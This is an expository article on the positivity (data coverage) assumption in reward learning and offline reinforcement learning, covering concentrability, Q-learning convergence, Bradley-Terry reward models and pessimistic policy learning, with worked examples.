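# Data coverage and the positivity assumption in reward learning and safe policy guarantees

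## What positivity means and where the assumption comes from

Positivity is the assumption that the process behind a dataset gives every relevant combination of a situation and an action a probability above zero. Statisticians formulated it for estimating the effect of a treatment from records instead of from a randomized experiment. Many theorems in machine learning now rely on it, such as those showing that a reward learned from human judgments is close to the true reward, or that a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained on previously collected data will perform safely.

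If an action never occurs in some situation, reward functions that assign it very different rewards there can fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish between them. This gap may do little harm in ordinary prediction, but training moves a policy towards the actions with the highest predicted reward, and an action without data can have a high predicted reward that no evidence supports. Researchers disagree about how far the data behind language models and robots satisfy positivity, and about which guarantees still hold when the data do not.

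### States, actions, policies and rewards

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary. A state s describes the current situation, and an action a is something the agent can do in it. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′, and the reward r(s, a) scores the action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing a in s.

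Take a delivery robot in a corridor of three cells that ends at a staircase. Its state is the cell where it stands, and its actions are forward, back and stop. The occupancy of a policy measures how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and, under the policy, the robot drives forward from cell 1, drives forward from cell 2, and then stops in cell 3 for good. These three pairs have occupancies of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.81. Every other pair has occupancy zero, including "forward from cell 3", which would send the robot down the stairs.

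Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same vocabulary to chatbots, calling the prompt the state, the response the action, and the language model the policy. Many methods model only this single step and treat prompts as independent. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer.

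An engineer can write the robot's reward by hand, say 1 for each step in cell 3 and −100 for a fall. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers fit a reward model to human judgments. If raters give scores, this is ordinary regression. If raters choose between two responses y and y′ to a prompt x, the usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = exp r(x, y) / (exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

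where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Developers pick the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable, and then train the policy to score well on it.

The value of a policy is the true reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted. Its regret is the value of the best policy minus its own. (In work on agents that learn while acting, regret usually means this gap added up over the whole course of learning.) Suppose the question about the president has three possible answers: the correct one, the outdated one, and a long invented life story, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. A reward model scores the correct and outdated answers perfectly but gives the invented one a 2. A policy that maximizes the model's score will tell the invented story, at a regret of 1 − (−1) = 2. If raters never saw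 an invented story, the model makes no error on any answer in its data.

### From medical treatments to reward models

Write D(s, a) for the probability with which a state-action pair enters the data. Positivity requires

D(s, a) > 0 for every relevant pair (s, a),

and strict positivity requires a single floor for all of them:

D(s, a) ≥ c > 0 for every relevant pair (s, a).

With finitely many state-action pairs, positivity implies strict positivity, because the smallest of the probabilities can serve as c. But the probabilities sum to one, so c cannot exceed one divided by the number of pairs, which is 1 in 10,000 for a robot with 1,000 states and 10 actions. With infinitely many states, such as continuous joint angles, the probability of an action can be positive in every state yet get arbitrarily close to zero, in which case no such c exists.

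The positivity condition entered statistics with *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1983). Rosenbaum and Rubin considered two treatments and assumed that each patient has two potential responses, one under each treatment, of which researchers see only one. To estimate the average effect without an experiment, they required 0 < pr(z = 1 | x) < 1, where z = 1 means that the patient receives the first treatment and x is the patient's recorded characteristics. They also required that, among patients with the same x, the choice of treatment is independent of the potential responses. A randomized experiment satisfies the first requirement, positivity, by design, since everyone in it has a chance of receiving each treatment.

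*A Survey on Causal Inference* (Yao, Chu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what goes wrong when positivity fails. If doctors always give medicine A to patients over 60, nobody can estimate what medicine B would do for those patients, because none of them received it.

*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability* extends the point to policies with a small example. A patient starts with a value of 0 or 1, each with probability one half, and treatment adds 1 to it. In the observed data, doctors never treat anyone. A prediction rule that returns the starting value for untreated patients and 0 for treated ones therefore matches every observation exactly. Under a new policy that treats everybody, however, the true outcome averages 1.5 while the rule predicts 0, and no amount of data from untreated patients would reveal the error.

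Researchers introduced strict positivity because positivity alone does not make estimates reliable. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, call positivity "overlap" and distinguish 0 < e(x) < 1 from the strict version, η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η, where e(x) is the probability of treatment and η is a fixed positive number. The best achievable variance of the estimated effect contains the term var(Y(1) | x)/e(x), the variance of outcomes under treatment divided by the probability of treatment. Dividing by a probability of one half doubles the outcome variance, while dividing by one in a thousand multiplies it by a thousand. If e(x) can be arbitrarily close to zero, this term can be arbitrarily large, so there is no guaranteed rate at which the estimate improves with more patients. This holds for methods that assume nothing about the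 shape of the outcome function; methods that make such assumptions can work with weaker overlap. D'Amour and colleagues also show that the strict condition becomes harder to meet as researchers record more characteristics per patient.

In reinforcement learning, the state takes the place of the patient's characteristics, the action takes the place of the treatment, and the reward takes the place of the outcome. The data probability factors into D(s, a) = D(s) · D(a | s). The medical version of positivity concerns only the second factor, because it takes the patient population as given and requires that each kind of patient could receive each treatment. But a robot that acts differently from the operators who recorded its data will also reach states they never visited, where D(s) itself can be zero. The medical version fits better for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, provided its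 users write the same kinds of prompts as the people who supplied the data.

Researchers often don't state the assumption. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviews 79 studies, some of which used reinforcement learning to look for better treatment policies. Of the 79 studies, 54 did not mention positivity, and the reinforcement learning studies left out their causal assumptions more often than studies using one of the older families of causal methods.

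### Probability zero and too few samples

A pair can be missing from a dataset for two reasons. In a structural violation of positivity, its probability is zero. In a practical violation, its probability is positive but the sample contains no cases, or too few to be useful. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call these violations "deterministic" and "stochastic". They describe the first as a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine the answer, and the second as a failure of estimability, meaning that enough data would determine the answer but the available sample does not.

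Suppose a developer has 10,000 independent state-action pairs recorded from the robot's operators, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of showing them drive forward from cell 3. The probability of seeing no such case is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 99%. If an interlock cuts the motor at the top of the stairs, so that driving forward is impossible, that probability becomes 100%. The dataset will therefore probably contain no such case with or without the interlock, although positivity holds only without it. Without the interlock, about three million samples would give a 95% chance of at least one case. But a single case would still be little evidence for estimating the reward, and a theorem that assumes a minimum probability of one in a million may require more samples than anyone will collect.

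Zivich and colleagues give an example with 246 people. Fifteen of them share one combination of characteristics, and all fifteen received the treatment under study, so the data include no untreated people with those characteristics to compare them with. Two different populations could have produced these data. In one, people with these characteristics cannot go untreated. In the other, they go untreated with probability 0.01, and the paper calls the researchers "unlucky" to have observed none, although a sample of fifteen would include no untreated people 86% of the time. Researchers have to use background knowledge to decide which population is the real one.

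The boundary is also less sharp in practice than in the formula. Doctors do not give penicillin to patients with a penicillin allergy, except by mistake, so the probability is not quite zero. Zivich and colleagues still count this as a structural violation, and their formal definition sets the threshold at a small ε instead of zero. That seems sensible, because occasional mistakes satisfy the formula but provide very little of what the assumption is meant to ensure. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* notes that gaps due to chance leave the theory intact but cause much the same difficulties in practice.

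### Four distributions

Arguments about coverage go astray when people move between four distributions without noticing.

The process that produced the data determines the data distribution D. That process might be the robot's operators acting out of habit, or contributors writing prompts and models answering them. Positivity is an assumption only about D.

The dataset contains finitely many samples from D. If there are more pairs than samples, some pairs will be missing whatever D is. Positivity can therefore hold even when a chatbot's training data lacks most conceivable conversations, and a very large dataset does not establish positivity.

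The trained policy has its own distribution, the occupancy d^π, which changes with every update while D stays fixed. Chen and colleagues name limited coverage and the mismatch between the data and the target policy as basic difficulties of learning from a fixed dataset. Liu and colleagues describe this problem in chatbots, where the policy drifts from its starting model and exploits weaknesses in the reward model. The policy that told an invented life story is a small example.

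Deployment introduces another distribution, because users write new prompts and the robot may be used in another building. A regret bound holds for the starting states and transition probabilities that its proof assumes. A policy could match D perfectly in the training corridor and still encounter state-action pairs with no data in another corridor.

### The concentrability coefficient

Positivity for every pair is more than some purposes need. To predict how one particular policy will do, it is enough that the data could contain the actions which that policy would take. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* states this as a generalized positivity condition: wherever the new policy gives an action positive probability, the observed process must do so as well. The concentrability coefficient turns this yes-or-no condition into a number:

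C(π) = the largest value of d^π(s, a) / D(s, a) over all pairs (s, a)

The table uses the earlier example of a single prompt about the president, with data in which 70% of the answers are correct, 29% are outdated and 1% are invented. It gives each policy's ratio for each answer, and the policy's coefficient is the largest of its three ratios.

| Policy | Correct (0.70) | Outdated (0.29) | Invented (0.01) | C(π) |
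|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the correct answer | 1.43 | 0 | 0 | 1.43 |
| Each answer one third of the time | 0.48 | 1.15 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Always the invented answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The coefficient works as an exchange rate between errors in the data and errors under the policy. Let err(s, a) be the absolute error of the reward model at a pair. Then

Σ d^π · err = Σ (d^π / D) · D · err ≤ C(π) · Σ D · err

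with the sums running over all pairs. The reward model in the example was off by 3 on the invented answer and right elsewhere. Its average error on the data is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03, which looks excellent. For the policy that always gives the invented answer, the average error is 100 × 0.03 = 3.

If the invented answer had probability zero in the data, the average error there would be zero, the coefficient would be infinite, and the inequality would set no limit. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, states more generally that when learning from fixed data, a large coefficient raises the number of samples required, however simple the problem is otherwise, and an infinite one rules out consistent improvement of the policy unless the developer adds further assumptions.

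Strict positivity bounds the coefficient for every policy. Since d^π never exceeds 1, a floor of c on the data probabilities gives C(π) ≤ 1/c. Many newer results need a finite coefficient only for one good policy, a condition called single-policy concentrability. Causal inference uses a similar ratio. D'Amour and colleagues note that strict overlap amounts to a bound on the density ratio between treated and untreated patients: if half the patients receive treatment and η is 0.01, the ratio must stay between 1/99 and 99. *Effects of projected increases in heat exposure on linguistic development*, a study of two-year-olds, compared the density of hypothetical temperatures with that of the temperatures the children had experienced. It treated extreme ratios as a sign of practical positivity violations and truncated them.

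### Why comparisons need pairs of responses

The discussion so far assumed that the data give a reward for each state-action pair, but comparisons give less information. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and two responses shown to a rater as the "treatment" and the rater's choice as the outcome. Positivity then requires 0 < P(x, y, y′) < 1 for every prompt x and all responses y and y′. Given this condition, along with the usual causal assumptions and the Bradley-Terry model, the data determine the difference in reward between any two responses to the same prompt. If 88% of raters prefer y to y′, for example, the difference is σ⁻¹(0.88), or about 2.

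The level of the rewards stays unknown because adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change any choice probability. This doesn't matter for a chatbot that only has to choose among responses to a given prompt.

Missing comparisons between responses do more damage. Suppose the question about the president has four answers in the data, two in English and two in Zulu, each making up a quarter of the answers that raters see. Raters compare the English answers only with each other, and the Zulu answers only with each other. Every answer has ample coverage, but adding 10 to the reward of both Zulu answers doesn't change the probability of any recorded choice, so the data can't show whether the best answer is in English or Zulu. A policy trained on the fitted reward will choose between the languages arbitrarily.

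The condition on all triples is stricter than necessary if the Bradley-Terry model is true. Under that model, reward differences add up, so comparing answer A with B and B with C also determines the difference between A and C. It is therefore enough for a chain of comparisons to connect the answers. However, estimation errors accumulate along the chain, and the method fails if raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no set of rewards can reproduce those preferences.

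A particular pair of responses is also much rarer than either response alone. If a model draws both responses independently and two particular answers each have probability 1 in 1,000, they are compared with each other in only 2 of every million comparisons. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons on that prompt would contain about 20 copies of each answer but have a 98% chance of containing no direct comparison between them.

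## The case for assuming that every state-action pair is covered

The best argument for positivity is that, without it, no method is guaranteed to find a good policy unless we make another assumption. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions often fit even infinite data equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this does no harm if they all have the same best policies. But if a state-action pair is missing from the data, two reward functions that fit equally well can have different best policies.

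Suppose the delivery robot reaches a fork where its operators always turned left, which earns a reward of 0.5. In one world the right-hand corridor is blocked and earns 0. In another it is a shortcut and earns 1. Both worlds produce the same data, so any learning method turns right with the same probability p in both. Its regret is 0.5p in the first world and 0.5(1 − p) in the second. Whatever p is, at least one of these is 0.25 or more, and more recordings of left turns won't lower that minimum.

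A rule such as "never do what the operators didn't do" sets p to 0. The robot then does fine if the corridor is blocked but has a regret of 0.5 if the shortcut exists. Such rules can be sensible, but adopting one means giving up the guarantee of a policy close to the best one. If the operators turn right even one time in a thousand, enough data will show which world the robot is in.

### From reward error to regret

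With positivity in place, a small error in the learned reward does imply a small regret. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned one, and ε the average error under the data distribution:

ε = Σ D(s, a) · |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)|

Take a one-step problem first, such as a chatbot answering a single prompt. Write J(π) for the value of a policy under the true reward and Ĵ(π) for its value under the learned reward. Let π\* be the best policy under r and π̂ the best policy under r̂. The regret of π̂ splits into three parts:

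J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle part is at most zero, because π̂ scores at least as high as any other policy on the learned reward. The first part is how much the learned reward underrates the best policy, and the last is how much it overrates the chosen one. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) uses the same step for a policy that is optimal in an estimated model of the whole environment, and bounds that policy's loss by the sum of the two policies' errors.

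Each remaining part is at most the average reward error under that policy's own occupancy. The developer knows only the average error under the data, and the concentrability coefficient converts one into the other:

regret ≤ C(π\*) · ε + C(π̂) · ε

Statisticians call this conversion a change of measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) works through a case in which a cautious maintenance crew replaces a machine at nine inspections in ten, whether it is good or worn. The policy under study keeps good machines and replaces worn ones. Its ratio for keeping a good machine is about 7.24, because the crew seldom keeps one. Its ratio for replacing a worn machine is slightly higher, at 7.32, even though the crew usually replaces worn machines, because it replaces machines so early that it seldom sees a worn one.

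Strict positivity with a floor of c caps every coefficient at 1/c, and so

regret ≤ 2ε / c

The second term in the sum, C(π̂), is the reason for requiring that the data cover *every* pair. A developer with a good policy in mind can check that the data cover it, which bounds C(π\*). But π̂ is produced by training and depends on where the reward model is wrong, so before training it could be any policy. A positive lower bound on the probability of every pair is the simplest condition that bounds C(π̂) in advance.

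A slightly longer calculation removes the factor of 2 and gives a bound of ε/c, because the errors at the pairs chosen by π\* and π̂ both count toward the same total ε, and the error cancels where the two policies choose the same pair. The bound also holds for rewards learned from comparisons, which are known only up to a constant for each prompt, if the developer measures ε after adding the best constant for each prompt.

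In a problem with many steps, the value of a policy is its average reward under the occupancy divided by 1 − γ. The bound picks up the same factor:

regret ≤ 2ε / (c(1 − γ))

The bound is ten times larger when γ is 0.9 and a hundred times larger when γ is 0.99. This version assumes that the developer learns only the reward and that π̂ is optimal for the learned reward under the true transition probabilities. If the developer also has to estimate the transitions, errors in those estimates add another term to the bound, as in *Adaptive Memory*.

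Covering every state-action pair is a weaker requirement than covering every trajectory. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), which cites uses of bounded concentrability going back to 2003, finds that the difference can be exponential. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two actions at each step, and the actions have no effect on the next state. If the data come from coin flips and the new policy always takes the first action, the new policy is twice as likely as the data to produce each pair it visits, but 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to produce its whole sequence of actions. Positivity for pairs therefore lets a learner combine parts of different trajectories into a policy that nobody ever carried out from start to finish. That advantage disappears when the state records the entire history, as the partial text of an answer does.

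### What the bound asks for in numbers

Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the rarest pair have a data probability of 10⁻⁶. To guarantee a regret below 0.1 in a one-step problem, the developer needs 2ε/10⁻⁶ < 0.1, or

ε < 5 × 10⁻⁸

An average error of 0.05 would be respectable for a reward model on this scale, but with that error the bound limits regret only to 100,000. This is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1.

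An average error doesn't show where the errors are, which is part of the trouble. A model that is off by 0.05 at every pair has an average error of 0.05 and a regret of at most 0.1. But the bound must also hold when all the error is on the rarest pair, where an error of 0.05 adds exactly 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the average.

A developer could aim directly for an error of 0.05 at each pair. If a single recorded reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, estimating the pair's mean reward to a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 observations. If the pair turns up once in a million samples, collecting those observations takes about 100 million samples. This is far less data than driving the average error down to 5 × 10⁻⁸ would require, but it is still a lot for one pair.

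One might hope that the division by c is an artefact of the proof. Two actions are enough to show that it isn't. At the top of the stairs, the robot can stop, with a true reward of 1, or drive forward, with a true reward of 0. Its operators drive forward once in a million times. The learned reward is exactly right for stopping but overrates driving forward by 1.1:

| Action | Data probability | True reward | Learned reward | Contribution to ε |
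|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.999999 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drive forward | 0.000001 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The policy that maximizes the learned reward drives forward, at a regret of 1, even though the average error is only about one in a million. The bound allows a regret of 2.2 here, or 1.1 without the factor of 2, which leaves little room to tighten it further. Clipping the learned rewards to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't prevent this, because both actions then score 1 and underrating "stop" by one part in ten million is enough to make the policy drive forward.

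The example assumes that the developer optimizes the learned reward completely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that wrong rewards on initially improbable outputs barely affect policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy using outputs sampled from that policy, because an output's influence on the update is proportional to its probability. That finding concerns one training method, while the bound applies to the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, however the developer finds it.

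### Why Q-learning must keep returning to every pair

The same assumption appears in one of the oldest guarantees of reinforcement learning. Q-learning keeps a table with one number Q(s, a) for each state-action pair, meant to be the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each observed transition it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b)]

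Here s′ is the next state and α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. All other entries stay as they were.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1. They assumed bounded rewards and, for every state-action pair, learning rates whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. The condition they considered most important is that the data include infinitely many transitions (which they call episodes) from every state-action pair. They conceded that this "may be considered a strong condition" but added that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists it first among the theorem's assumptions.

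Their proof shows what the condition does by using a card game. Each observed transition is written on a card, with the newest on top, and the bottom card holds the initial guesses for the whole table. A player who wants to take action a in state s discards cards from the top until one matches both s and a. The player then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there, and continues with the cards below it. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial guess for that state-action pair, and the game ends.

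Watkins and Dayan show that the table after n transitions contains exactly the best achievable scores in the game with n cards, and that the game resembles the real environment more and more closely as the deck grows. The second result fails if a state-action pair has no cards, because every search for that pair reaches the bottom of the deck and returns the initial guess.

A few cards are not enough either. With ten matching cards and a learning rate of 0.1, the player misses them all with probability 0.9¹⁰, so the initial guess still makes up about 35% of the estimate. With learning rates below 1, that share goes to zero only if the rates for the pair add up to infinity, which takes infinitely many updates. Rewards and next states are also random, and a finite number of observations can't average out the randomness completely.

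An error at one pair also spreads to others through the maximum in the update. In the robot's corridor, let the reward be 1 for each step spent in cell 3, the penalty for falling be 100, and γ be 0.9. Stopping permanently in cell 3 is then worth 10. If the developer starts every entry at 20 to encourage exploration, but trains on recordings in which nobody drove forward from cell 3, that entry stays at 20. The entry for stopping in cell 3 settles at 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 instead of 10, and the entry for driving forward from cell 2 settles at 18 instead of 9. The finished policy picks the action with the higher entry in cell 3, so the robot drives down the stairs. It would have stopped if the table had started at 0, so the outcome depends on the initial values, even with infinitely many recordings of every other pair.

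Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, checked a version of the convergence theorem in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The coverage condition is that the chain of state-action pairs in the recorded behaviour must be irreducible, meaning that every pair can eventually lead to every other. In a finite chain, this ensures that every pair keeps coming back. Zhang also excludes chains that repeat in a fixed cycle. Zhang remarks that an earlier thesis had considered this theorem nearly within reach, but had left out the proof that the learning rates used at each pair add up to infinity, which is hard to formalize.

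Irreducibility rules out any action that cannot be undone. For example, a robot that breaks when it falls down the stairs will never return to cell 1. Watkins and Dayan's version avoids this because their transitions needn't be consecutive, so someone can carry the robot back up and repair it. Their condition still requires infinitely many falls, which is a safety problem with a real robot. In a simulator the falls do no harm, and the assumption holds by design if the learner can sample any pair at will, which Chen and colleagues treat as a separate setting.

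### How much data the rarest pair costs

A convergence theorem describes the limit and gives no sample size. More recent work does, and the answer depends on the minimum occupancy μ_min, the long-run share of steps that the recorded behaviour spends on its least visited pair. (This share counts all steps equally, unlike the discounted occupancy used so far.) Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, proved a bound that grows in proportion to 1/μ_min, where the best earlier one had grown with its square. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, then improved its dependence on γ. Chen and colleagues give the result for rewards between 0 and 1. To bring every entry of the table within ε of its correct value, with ε here the largest error and not an average, Q-learning needs a number of transitions of the order of

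1 / (μ_min (1 − γ)⁴ ε²) + t_mix / (μ_min (1 − γ))

apart from constants and logarithms. The mixing time t_mix measures how long the recorded behaviour takes to forget where it started. The second term is a one-off cost, and the first dominates when ε is small.

Two datasets have 1,000 state-action pairs each. In one, the operators visit all pairs equally often, so μ_min is 1/1,000. In the other, a single pair has a probability of 10⁻⁹. The table gives the first term for both datasets and for a case in between, with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and values from 0 to 10. It also gives the time needed to record that many transitions at ten per second.

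| Least visited pair | 1/μ_min | Transitions (first term) | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (all pairs equal) | 10³ | 10⁹ | about 3 years |
| 1 in a million | 10⁶ | 10¹² | about 3,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁹ | 10¹⁵ | about 3 million years |

The constants would change every row, but the ratio between the first and last rows would stay at a million, entirely because of one state-action pair out of a thousand.

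A better analysis of Q-learning can't remove this dependence, since Chen and colleagues report a matching lower bound for the first term. The reason also applies beyond Q-learning. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) constructs two problems that differ only in the average reward of one pair, which the recorded behaviour visits with a small probability λ. Steps spent elsewhere carry no information about which problem is real, so T steps provide only about λT useful observations. If λ is one in a billion, a billion steps yield one useful observation on average. The same problem arises at the robot's fork if the probability of a right turn is slightly above zero.

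*Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Peng, 2026) has since reduced the second, one-off term. It is now the longest expected time to get from one pair to another when the recorded behaviour runs in reverse, without the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). The first term is unchanged. Peng also proves that no choice of learning rate can help with a pair that hasn't come up yet. In Peng's example, every correct value is 1/(1 − γ) and the table starts at zero, so a single unvisited pair keeps the largest error at 1/(1 − γ), however accurate the other entries are.

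The example also shows a weakness of guarantees for the whole table, which require enough data on the rarest pair even when the regret doesn't depend on it. Both actions in the example earn the same reward and lead to the same states, so every policy is optimal and the regret is always zero. Guarantees for pessimistic variants of Q-learning replace μ_min with the coverage of one good policy.

Positivity is therefore sufficient but not necessary. If rewards cannot exceed 1 and a recorded answer to a prompt is known to earn 1, a developer can choose that answer without any data on the alternatives. Assuming positivity supports a claim about the limit of infinite data. With finitely many pairs and independent samples, every pair appears infinitely often in that limit, so the estimates converge and the regret goes to zero.

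Positivity alone doesn't determine how much data is enough, because it allows the probability of a disastrous action to be arbitrarily small. Calculating a sample size requires an actual value for c or μ_min. A developer who chooses what to sample knows that value, but with recorded data someone has to estimate it, and it depends on the state-action pair with the fewest observations.

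## The case that covering one good policy is enough

The sample sizes in the previous section depend on the rarest state-action pair, even when no sensible policy would use it. For example, operators don't drive a robot down the stairs, so their recordings lack data on something the robot shouldn't do anyway. Work on offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed dataset, has shown that such gaps can be harmless. The data only need to cover the pairs that one good policy visits, provided the training method gives low scores to actions with little data.

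### One policy instead of all policies

This weaker condition, called single-policy concentrability, requires the concentrability coefficient C(π\*) to be finite for one good policy π\*, usually the best one. Older theory required the coefficient's maximum over all policies to be finite. Suppose the recordings from the robot's corridor have the data probabilities below, and the good policy drives to cell 3 and stops there.

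| State-action pair | Occupancy under the good policy | Data probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from cell 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Forward from cell 2 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stop in cell 3 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 2.03 |
| Forward from cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The good policy's coefficient is 2.03. The missing pair doesn't raise it, because the good policy never uses that pair and 0/0 counts as 0 by convention. A policy that drives down the stairs has an infinite coefficient, so the maximum over all policies is infinite and the older theorems give no guarantee. If the operators had spent a tenth of their recorded steps driving down the stairs, the other probabilities would shrink by a tenth and the good policy's coefficient would rise to 0.81/0.36 = 2.25, so by this measure recordings of the bad action waste a small amount of data.

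Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) built a theory of offline learning on this coefficient in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. Earlier methods suited one of two extremes, either recordings by an expert, which a developer can imitate, or recordings that cover everything. The coefficient puts both on one scale. It equals 1 when the best policy produced the data, and it grows as that policy's actions become rarer in the data.

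Covering a good policy doesn't help a developer who picks whichever action has the highest average reward in the data. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and makes up most of the data, while each other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of the others appears only once and happens to give 1, it has the highest average. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, for any sample size of 500 or more, there are problems where this rule gets almost 0.3 less reward on average than the best action, even though the best action makes up more than 90% of the data.

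*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) attributes such losses to a "spurious correlation" between the choice of action and errors in the estimates. Each action's average reward is correct in expectation, but the developer selects an action because its average is high, which favours averages that are too high by luck. Suppose 1,000 actions all have a true mean reward of 0, and the data contain one observation of each, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The highest observed reward will be about 3.2.

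### Estimate, subtract, optimize

Pessimism corrects for this. The developer first estimates the reward of every action, then subtracts a penalty that is larger where there are fewer data, and finally picks the policy with the highest resulting lower bound. Here is the calculation for two actions, with a penalty of 1/√n for an action seen n times:

| Action | Times seen | Average reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
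|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

B has the highest average, but A has the highest lower bound, so the pessimistic choice is A. If B's true mean is 0.3, choosing B loses about 0.3. If it is 0.9, choosing A loses about 0.3, but only a little more data would correct that mistake, since B's lower bound passes A's after 11 observations with an average of 0.9.

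The penalty of 1/√n keeps the arithmetic simple but is slightly too small for a high-confidence guarantee. Rashidinejad and colleagues use √(log(2K/δ)/(2n)), where K is the number of actions and δ is the allowed failure probability. For an action that never occurs, they use a penalty of 1. With two actions and a failure probability of 5%, the formula gives about 1.5/√n. Using these penalties doesn't change the choice in the example.

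In a problem with many steps, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step. They estimate each action's value as its reward plus the value already computed for the next state, subtract the penalty, and limit the result to the range of possible values. They then choose the action with the highest result and carry its value back to the previous step. An action that occurs often in the data can therefore still get a low score if it leads to states with little data. The penalty is the same term that exploration algorithms often add as a bonus for rarely tried actions, with its sign reversed.

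### Why the loss is at most twice the penalty

Take a one-step problem again, with estimated rewards r̂ and true rewards r. A penalty b is valid if, with high probability,

|r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| ≤ b(s, a) for all pairs at once.

Let B(π) be the average penalty under a policy π, and let L(π) = Ĵ(π) − B(π) be its lower bound, where Ĵ(π) is its estimated value. The pessimistic policy π̂ maximizes L. If the penalty is valid, then for any other policy π

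J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) ≥ J(π) − 2B(π)

The first inequality holds because L never exceeds the true value. The second holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound. For the third, the estimate Ĵ(π) can be too low by at most B(π), and L(π) subtracts B(π) once more. Rearranged, the chain reads

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2B(π)

Jin, Ren, Yang and Wang give a short proof of this kind in *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022). For problems with many steps, Jin and colleagues prove that the regret is at most twice the sum of the penalties the best policy would incur along its path.

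The bound in the previous section also contained C(π̂), the coefficient of the policy that training happens to produce, which is why it required data on every pair. The new bound doesn't contain C(π̂). The estimate of π̂'s value can still be wrong, but only by being too low, which does no harm here. The bound also holds for every comparison policy at once, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which policies the data cover well. In the example with two actions, and given a valid penalty, the pessimistic choice is at most 0.02 worse than A. The bound allows it to be up to 2 worse than B, which is uninformative.

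Single-policy concentrability turns the penalty into a sample size. With N samples, a pair occurs about N · D(s, a) times, so its penalty is about 1/√(N · D(s, a)). Averaging this over the S pairs that a deterministic best policy uses, one per state, gives

regret ≤ 2B(π\*) ≤ 2 · √(S · C(π\*) / N)

apart from constants and logarithms. With 100 states, a coefficient of 2 and a million samples, the right-hand side is about 0.03. A disastrous action with probability zero in the data has no effect on it.

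No method can do much better in the worst case. For problems with at least two states, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, and both contain C(π\*) − 1 instead of C(π\*). When the data come almost entirely from the best policy, the regret therefore falls in proportion to 1/N, as in imitation, instead of 1/√N. The exception is a single-state problem in which the best action makes up more than half of the data. A developer can then ignore the rewards and choose the most frequent action, and the expected loss shrinks exponentially with N. Pessimism can't match that rate without giving up its guarantee for data in which the best action is rarer.

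### Sample sizes without the rarest pair

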